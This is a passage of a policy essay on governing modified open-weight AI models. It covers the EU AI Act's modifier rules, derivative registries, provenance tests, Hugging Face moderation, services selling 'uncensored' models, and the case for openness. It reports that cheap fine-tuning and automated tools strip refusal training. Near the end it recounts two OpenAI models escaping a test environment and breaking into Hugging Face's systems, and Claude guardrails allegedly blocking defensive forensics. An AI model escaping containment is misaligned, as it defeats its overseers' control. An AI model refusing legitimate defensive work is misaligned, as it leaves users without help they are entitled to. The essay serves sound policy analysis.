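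Competition seems to be a large part of the reason. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Meta's release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Restrictions also annoy people who don't intend to misuse a model. Liu, Yu and colleagues sampled 331 Hugging Face discussions about general-purpose language models in *When Models Meet Users* (2026). Access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics, more than any other subject in their detailed breakdown, and barriers to getting Llama models were especially prominent.

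A developer can't easily reverse this choice. It can release its next model under stricter terms, but anyone who has the Apache version can keep using it under Apache. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence let the company update the terms to comply with new laws and required users to accept the update or stop using the model, but its 2026 agreement makes the grant irrevocable. A developer that wants a retesting rule therefore has to add it before release and accept that some modifiers will choose a rival model without one.

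## The case for legal duties on modifiers: the European rule

A law can bind everyone who modifies a model, whatever its licence allows, while a licence binds only the people who agree to it and has to be enforced by the developer. The argument for such a law starts with the modifier's control over the changes. When Ana fine-tunes Llama, she chooses the new objective and the data and decides whether to publish the result. Meta makes none of these choices and usually doesn't know about them. If her version is dangerous in a way the original wasn't, she is the one who could have tested it or kept it to herself.

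A further, practical reason for these duties is that rules for original developers can become ineffective if the next person undoes what the rules required (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). A modifier can raise the risk, even by accident, by making a model more capable or by weakening its safety features. But the paper also notes that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to recognise the risks they are adding, while the original developer can't predict every modification.

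In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on both versions to separate the developer's contribution from the modifier's. If only the modified version fails the tests, the modification is probably at fault. This is easy with open weights because anyone can download the original. It works less well for a stripped model, whose dangerous answers result from both the developer's decision to leave the knowledge in and the modifier's decision to remove the refusals.

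### Who counts as a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts a limited version of this argument into law. It places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider is a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the uploader, not the site that stores the file, is the provider.

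A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties.

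These definitions leave out some modifiers. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and uses it only in private hasn't placed it on the market, though other laws still apply to what they do with it. The Act also covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives a model away can still meet that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads one under a pseudonym could argue that their upload doesn't. This could matter a lot because many downloads are of models uploaded by individual users.

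### A significant change

The Act recognises that people can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying it, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The Commission's guidelines fill this gap. A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines then give an "indicative criterion" for such a change:

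compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of new data and, for the most advanced models, to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

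Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant general threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose model. Most models in each group used more compute than the general threshold, so the rule is usually stricter for the modifier when the real figure is unknown.

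The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. On that reading, Moonshot did not legally create a new model when it trained Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, but another company that did the same training could have become the provider of a new one.

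### What the modifier then owes

A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data and what they did with it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must meet the extra duties for such models.

| Modifier's position | Duties as a model provider |
|---|---|
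| No significant change | None |
| Significant change to an ordinary general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, all for the modification only; an EU representative if the modifier is outside the EU |
| The same, but released under a qualifying open-source licence | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
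| Significant change to a model with systemic risk | All the duties in the second row, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft |

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. To qualify, the provider of any other model must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and pass on the model freely. The European Commission accepts terms that require attribution or the same licence for derivatives, but no other restrictions on use, so a licence with a list of forbidden uses, such as Llama's, doesn't seem to qualify. A licence that required modifiers to repeat safety tests would probably fail as well, because the guidelines define modification as a right to make changes without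 restrictions. The exemption thus gives developers another small reason to drop terms that might have protected a model's safeguards.

The rule regulates the safety of a modification only when the model has systemic risk. For other models, none of the duties concerns refusals or dangerous knowledge. Ana could take a model below the systemic-risk level, train it to answer every harmful request, using enough compute to become its provider, and publish it under an Apache license. She would meet all her duties with a copyright policy and a summary of her training data.

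### The threshold in numbers

A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

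A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the thresholds with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same model.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute is unknown | About 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on as much text as it took to restore filtered biology | 305 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
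| Small fine-tuning run | 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The small run uses five million times less compute than the threshold, but fine-tuning on that scale can undo refusal training. The attack in the PATCHER experiments used a thousand examples, or a million tokens if they averaged a thousand tokens each. Training on them a hundred times would still use 50,000 times less compute than the threshold.

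Data filtering is harder to undo, but training on the 305 million tokens that restored the missing biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' model would still take only about 1/16,000 of the threshold compute in this example. Merging models or editing their weights directly may involve no further training.

The threshold measures how much training the modifier did, which is a reasonable guide to how much the model has learned but a poor one to whether its safeguards remain, because removing refusals mostly exposes knowledge the model already had from the developer's training. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, since training on a million tokens can also teach a model a company's writing style. A threshold low enough to cover every model stripped of its safeguards would cover nearly every harmless derivative too.

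The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The modifiers most likely to meet it are companies that apply a very large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing open model. These companies are also the most likely to have the staff to fulfil the duties.

### A presumption or the whole test?

Official texts differ on whether someone who modifies a model using less than the threshold of one third of its original compute can ever become a provider. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and exceeding the threshold is only an indication that it does. But the European Commission's Q&A page on the guidelines states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute,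 though it adds that each case still needs its own assessment.

Lawyers have mostly followed the guidelines. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats the one-third compute threshold as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats it as an indicator of whether a change is material. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports more recent answers from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, which explain that duties may also shift with the level of modification and with who has operational control over the result.

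The threshold for modifiers is better read as a presumption. The guidelines also call the 10²³ figure for general-purpose models an indicative criterion, and they explicitly allow exceptions above and below it. They don't repeat those exceptions for modifiers, which slightly supports the stricter reading, but it would be odd for the same phrase to mean a rough guide in one place and a fixed boundary in another.

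This matters most for someone who strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk. They would use almost no compute, but could well change the systemic risk significantly. If the one-third threshold is only a presumption, the Commission could treat them as a provider and require them to assess and reduce the risks of the modified model. If it is the whole test, they have no duties as a provider. The Commission would probably find it awkward to bring a case against them after publishing an answer that suggests the threshold is the whole test. Neither text binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

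### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

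The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. Both companies train their own models, so these requests are little evidence of how the Commission would treat a modifier. The CADE Project reports that the AI Office expects to use its formal powers when talks about voluntary compliance aren't enough.

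It probably couldn't check many modifiers anyway. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 models built on Qwen alone. Uuk describes an open letter that criticizes the most demanding duties for relying on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute they used. The one-third rule needs two such figures, one from the original developer and one from the modifier.

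### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give organisations more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The guidelines' one-third threshold therefore still applies as of December 2026.

The amendment also added a ban that deals with safeguards much more directly. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the law's purpose, list data cleaning and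 refusal training among the possible safeguards.

This rule has no compute threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a model for the forbidden purpose and puts the resulting system on the market breaks the law even if the training took a few minutes. Using a system for that purpose is also illegal, including when the user has bypassed its safeguards. The original provider must consider foreseeable ways to bypass those safeguards without "significant technical modification", which suggests that lawmakers didn't expect providers to prevent every kind of retraining. If people do bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as a factor.

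The ban covers AI systems, meaning products that contain a model, so someone who uploads only weights might argue that it doesn't apply to them. The ban works partly because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output fairly precisely. That would be much harder for help with hacking, where the same answer may serve a defender or an attacker.

### Testing for risk instead of compute

Hacker and Holweg want to keep a compute threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, in which the modifier checks whether a change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They borrow an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by how severe, how frequent and how easy to notice each failure would be.

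In one of their examples, a model generates a false claim that a law professor committed a crime, because its fine-tuning data contained several news reports about similar accusations at the same institution. A compute test would miss this if the fine-tuning used only a tiny amount of compute. The model's general abilities might not change either, but the professor could still be seriously harmed.

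Hacker and Holweg would also treat anyone who substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules. Unlike a licence, liability law can give an injured person, such as the professor, their own claim. But Hacker and Holweg want to use the same test to decide who becomes a provider and who becomes a manufacturer, so a test that is too narrow would release a modifier from both kinds of responsibility.

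A risk test fits the problem of removed refusals much better than a compute test, but it is harder to apply. A modifier can estimate compute from the size of the model and the data, whereas judging risk takes skill, and two honest people may disagree. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small companies. But the test would mainly help modifiers who want to know whether they have damaged a model's safeguards, because someone who removes refusals on purpose already knows and won't report it.

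### Guidance first, or duties on the original developer

Williams and colleagues are more cautious about regulating modifiers directly. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and their number is growing, so one set of duties is unlikely to suit all of them and could discourage useful work. If governments regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues would use criteria to single out those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These modifiers might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents.

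Governments could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by building in safeguards and limiting which changes people can make. This puts the work on a few well-resourced companies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this approach won't address every risk, could make developers too restrictive, and may leave a regulator unable to step in when the developer's measures fail.

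Requiring the original developer to reduce modification risks suits closed models better than open ones. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data and refuse a job. Once it has published the weights, it can't limit how others modify them, so it has to reduce the risks beforehand by filtering its own training data, making the safeguards harder to remove or withholding the weights.

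A third possibility is to pass no new rules for modifiers, but to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to them. Guidance could do some good, because many modifiers weaken safeguards without meaning to and would presumably follow simple advice on how to check whether they have. Guidance won't stop anyone who wants to remove the safeguards. Liability might, though anonymous modifiers are as hard to sue under liability law as under a licence.

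Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers, and say any law on original developers should include some requirements about later modification. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and prepare targeted duties for them in case those measures leave too much risk. The case for targeted duties has become stronger since they wrote in March 2025, because removing an open model's refusals now exposes much stronger abilities than it did then.

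A modest duty could apply to anyone who commercially publishes a modified version of a model with systemic risk, however little compute they used. They would have to repeat the original developer's safety tests and publish any results that got worse. For this to work, the original developer would have to publish the tests in a form that others can run.

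## The case for acting through model hosts and registries

Licences and legal duties have to reach each person who modifies a model, and there are far too many of these people for a developer or regulator to track. But nearly all of them depend on someone else to store and distribute their work. If Hugging Face set a condition for every upload, it would reach more derivative models than Meta could by suing people, including models uploaded under pseudonyms.

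A host can only make a model harder to find and download. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the resulting models to everyone. Restricting access through hosts would hinder someone with little skill much more than a well-funded group.

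### What a registry of derivatives would record

Before a host can apply a rule to a model, it has to know what the model is. A registry is a record of models that states who made each one and which model it came from. To be useful for safety, each entry would need at least:

- the uploader and a way to contact them
- the parent model or models, including the version
- the kind of change, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression
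- the results of the same safety tests before and after the change
- a fingerprint of the files

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same code, but changing one weight produces a different one. A host can therefore use fingerprints to block exact copies of a model it has removed, but not compressed copies. To find compressed copies, it needs the links between parents and derivatives. The links would also help users, who could see that a model lost its refusals two generations ago even if the latest uploader did not mention it.

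Hugging Face already records some information about which models were built from which. Uploaders can name a parent model in the description file and say how they changed it, and the site uses these entries to draw family trees. But naming a parent is voluntary, and the site doesn't verify what uploaders enter.

Government registers cover even fewer derivatives. Since 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Local authorities there keep a simpler register of applications that call a filed model. The European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

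| Record | What it covers | Derivatives it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's parent links | Any model on the site whose uploader names a parent | Those with a missing or false link |
| China's filings | Services offered to the public in China | Weights that someone only uploads |
| The EU's list | Models with systemic risk | Nearly all, because few modifications reach the one-third compute threshold |

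A registry that relies on uploaders to declare a model's parent honestly is easy to evade. An uploader can leave the parent out, name the wrong one, or open a new account after a removal. The people with the most reason to do this are also the most important to find. A host could require a declaration and check it, and a false answer would be enough to justify removing the model.

### How to infer a model's parent

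Casper and colleagues describe several ways to check where a model came from. Two are statistical tests from 2025, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Nikolic and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues' simplest test compares weights. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since someone could shuffle them along with their connections and the model would give the same answers. Two models that started from different random weights have no reason to put similar neurons in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's order. The test measures how similar two models are, position by position. It then shuffles one model's neurons T times and counts the number of shuffles, k, that look at least as similar as the real order. If the models are unrelated, the probability of a result this extreme is at most

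p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 999 shuffles of the neurons matches as well as the real order, p is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Someone could defeat the simple version by shuffling the neurons before uploading the model. A second version first matches neurons by how they respond to text. It is much harder to evade but doesn't give an exact probability.

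Nikolic and colleagues' test needs only the models' outputs. It gives the suspected parent and the suspected derivative the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Even unrelated models sometimes choose the same token, so the test also measures how often the suspected derivative matches unrelated models. If the suspected derivative matches the suspected parent significantly more often, the test reports it as a derivative. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the derivatives the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed.

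Those error rates would look worse on a site with millions of models. Suppose a host checks 100,000 uploads against one parent and 1,000 of them really are its derivatives. If the test finds 85% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

850 / (850 + 990) ≈ 46%

A match is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a model, but a poor reason to delete it automatically.

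Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers inherits no weights that could be traced. Developers could plant a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the model. Casper and colleagues explain that users can disable watermarks that depend on how the model generates text. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but making them both robust and hard to notice is difficult. They also describe cryptographic proofs that a model went through a particular training process. A company could use such a proof to win customers' trust, but someone who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to provide one.

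None of these tests shows whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests. For that, the host has to ask it some. At about two operations per parameter for each token, 200 answers of 500 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model would take

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 200 × 500 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

A data-centre chip can do that in minutes at most, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle for small language models. A host would need several chips just to load a model the size of Ergo, however. Casper and colleagues emphasise the number of models, the variety of their designs and the constant flow of new ones. A host would also have to keep its questions secret, or uploaders could train a model to refuse only those.

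### Who makes and copies stripped models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how stripped models spread. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 17,727 candidates by using 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates into categories and reject false matches, which made up 30.3% of the total.

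| What the remaining 12,360 pages contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

These figures count pages on the site, so the same weights posted on two pages count twice. Other counts are lower because they rely on labels. According to a WYSU radio report (2026), over 6,000 models had a label for one common kind of removal in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

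Making a stripped model and copying it are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts compressed models to run on ordinary computers, but only 24% of the makers also compressed models. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, with 2,905, 936 and 364 each. The largest takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. The smallest of the three belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and claims to be on the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be two groups.

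There were 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but that average depends heavily on one maker, whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people. Without that maker, the average is

(8,164 − 1,800) / (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9

Acting against the makers of stripped models has become less practical since late 2025, when someone released a free tool that automates removing refusals. People published about 89 original stripped models a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

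About 38% of the pages used Chinese base models and 57% used Western ones. The Chinese share was 1% in early 2024 and has stayed between 43% and 55% since the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models. A host can apply one rule to all of these models, whatever country the original developer is in.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or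 harmful purposes.

The 25% figure is shaky. A language model did the classification in a single pass, with no human check, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. If s is the true malicious share, and the classifier catches 90% of malicious applications but wrongly flags 10% of the others, then

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.25

which gives a true share of about 19%. A classifier that missed more malicious applications and flagged fewer harmless ones could just as easily have produced an underestimate. The count also says little about harm, because most of the applications seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly seven each.

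The applications point to a second intermediary, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer that has its own library of models to download. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because it was in Ollama's library and developers could add it with a single command. The number of new applications started rising in mid-2025, months before the surge in new stripped models, and 10a Labs links the rise in applications to Ollama becoming easier to use. If that's right, removing one popular family from a convenient library could affect more applications than deleting thousands of obscure uploads.

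### Concentration and persistence

Supporters of action by hosts can point to the three accounts. 10a Labs calls copying the narrowest point in the supply chain and expects changes there to affect more of the supply than similar action against makers. Because the largest account already automates much of its work, Hugging Face could ask it to run a refusal test before each conversion and hold back models that fail.

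But the study shows how concentrated copying is when hardly anyone interferes with it. People may use the three accounts because they are quick and reliable. Over a thousand other accounts already do the same job, so if the three stopped, others could probably take over much of their work. Hosts might still gain something from the disruption, especially if new accounts took time to win users' trust.

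10a Labs is more pessimistic about removals. Deleting an original doesn't remove the model, because compressed copies remain in separate accounts and on separate sites. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so we can't tell how much the removal reduced the supply.

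Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded many of the deleted models to Hugging Face. If about 5,000 reappeared there, that is around a tenth of the total, so most of the deleted models did not move to the largest alternative site. More may have reappeared on other sites or in private collections.

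How much it helps to remove copies of a model from hosts and registries depends on the harm. Someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the tool takes an hour to find, so removing nine copies out of ten could prevent a lot of abuse. A criminal group planning a serious cyberattack needs only one copy and can spend longer looking for it.

### Hugging Face's rules and removals

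Hugging Face already claims broad powers over what people upload. Its content policy dated 10 April 2025, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lets the site remove content and suspend accounts. Uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The policy also restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The site can moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, and ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria for doing so. Hugging Face could therefore restrict models stripped of their safety constraints without writing a new policy.

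The word "designed" is the difficulty, because a model that answers every request will help with malware, but its maker can say that they designed it only to stop refusing. GitHub's policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, has a similar problem. It bans projects that encourage the use of AI for child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This works for a tool that advertises its purpose but is much less effective against a general model with a neutral description.

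Hugging Face's removals seem to follow the same logic, though not consistently. In early October 2026, it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its name as being for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other stripped models from the same uploader were still online in November, as was another uploader's model, whose makers claimed it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one and not the others. If Hugging Face removes models because of their names, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a different name.

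The difference between the versions may be small in practice. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. These tests measured the model's capabilities and refusals, which don't depend on what the uploader calls it.

Enforcement is also uneven where the rules are clearer. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central, including consent to how people's identities appear. Yet in July 2026 a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) identifies the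 watchdog as AI Forensics and reports scrutiny from EU and UK regulators. The EU's new ban on AI systems for making such images should give the site a stronger reason to act.

People disagree about whether hosts should remove language models that have been stripped of their refusals. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, said he felt torn. Security teams may want a model that will discuss attacks, and researchers need stripped models to study how refusals work. OpenAI made a stripped model to test gpt-oss.

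Instead of deleting models that no longer refuse harmful requests, a host could test each derivative of the most capable open models and gate access to those that fail, requiring users to identify themselves and give a reason. The rule would then depend on the model's behaviour, and security researchers could still get access. One of the stripped models that Stokel-Walker found already required users to accept conditions, but such gates are of little use when the uploader decides whether to have one. Ungated copies elsewhere would weaken even a gate run by the host.

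### Nvidia's planned purchase

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. He also said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. The purchase still needs clearance from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

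Nvidia has the money and chips to test models on a scale that Hugging Face might not be able to afford alone. It also has a reputation to protect and many government customers. But it sells the hardware that people use to run and modify open models, so it benefits when there are more of them. Huang also describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so Nvidia would be deciding whether its competitors' models are too dangerous to host.

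The more a safety policy relies on one host, the more that host's owner matters. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. If hosts published their criteria, gave reasons for each removal and allowed independent appeals, it would be harder to disguise a commercial decision as a safety measure. These steps would also address the unexplained removals that Stokel-Walker found.

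### Companies that sell access to stripped models

Some companies run models whose safety training has been removed on their own machines and charge for access. Like other hosted services, they could screen requests and close accounts, but they attract customers by promising not to refuse requests.

In August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a service built on GLM-5.3 with many of the model's safeguards removed. It advertised the service for offensive hacking work that other models refuse. A spokesperson told Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that the company's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company can evidently keep some limits, so the lack of limits on hacking is a business decision. In October, it launched a cheaper version of the service, the same week that researchers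 disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites (Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

Venice.ai shows how these services can also add to the supply of downloadable models. 10a Labs reports that Venice sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones, and charges between $0.20 and $0.50 per million input tokens for two of its uncensored text models. Venice also commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from an established maker of such models. Other people then published 73 compressed or converted copies of it on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or Venice's service.

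These companies are easier to regulate than pseudonymous uploaders because they have names, bank accounts and suppliers. A supplier, such as a cloud provider or the developer of a closed model that they resell, could make screening a condition of doing business. However, Wright found no US federal policy requiring AI developers to build in particular safeguards, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

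Requiring such services to screen for serious misuse would matter most for the largest models. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many people to run at home without such a service. A model the size of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, stripped of its safeguards, is far more useful to an attacker, but most attackers would have to rent hardware to run it or pay a company that already has the hardware.

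## The case for open weights without added constraints

Many companies and researchers think that developers, hosts and governments should add few or no constraints to open-weight models. They accept that people can remove a model's safeguards, but they think that the benefits of open weights are large and that critics haven't shown how much more harm people can do with these models than without them.

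### Why supporters want the weights

More than 200 organisations made this case in Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Venice, but not Anthropic. They argue that an organisation with its own copy of a model can control its data, adapt the model to its work and avoid depending on one supplier. They add that it can use a cheap specialised model for routine tasks and pay for a leading model only when it needs one. Many signatories would profit from open weights because they sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use with open models.

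Some uses need a model that runs locally. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, for which a delay of even a few tens of milliseconds in reaching a distant server is too long. A local copy also keeps working when the network fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) adds that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that someone already has. This permanence worries people who study misuse, but a hospital that has spent a year testing a model may want it.

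Safety researchers need weights too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that much work on how models function internally is impossible without them, and that companies often retire closed models, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues, for example, both tested their tamper-resistance defences on Meta's Llama models, which they could change as they liked. Weights aren't enough for every question, though. To find out where a model's bias came from, for instance, researchers also need the training data.

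Supporters also worry about who decides what a model may say. Some people who modify models regard refusal training as censorship and call their own versions "uncensored". Kapoor and colleagues argue more moderately that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, and that this matters more as people come to rely on models for information and communication. With open weights, others can make a different choice. For example, one group of researchers used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments, because most closed models would have suppressed that behaviour.

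This is a strong argument against letting a few companies settle political or moral questions for everyone, but a much weaker one for helping strangers write malware, which most societies already restrict in other ways. Open weights also don't guarantee much variety in practice, because downloads are concentrated on a small share of models and most users accept whatever those models' developers decided.

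### When a refusal gets in a defender's way

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In an account quoted by Brookings, Hugging Face said it first tried two closed Claude models to investigate, but their guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". It then used Nvidia's compressed version of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it reconstruct the intrusion.

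The incident supports the case for openness because OpenAI's closed models caused harm even though it had full control over them, and the safeguards on other closed models then obstructed the victim. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published argue more generally that defenders need models with abilities comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use.

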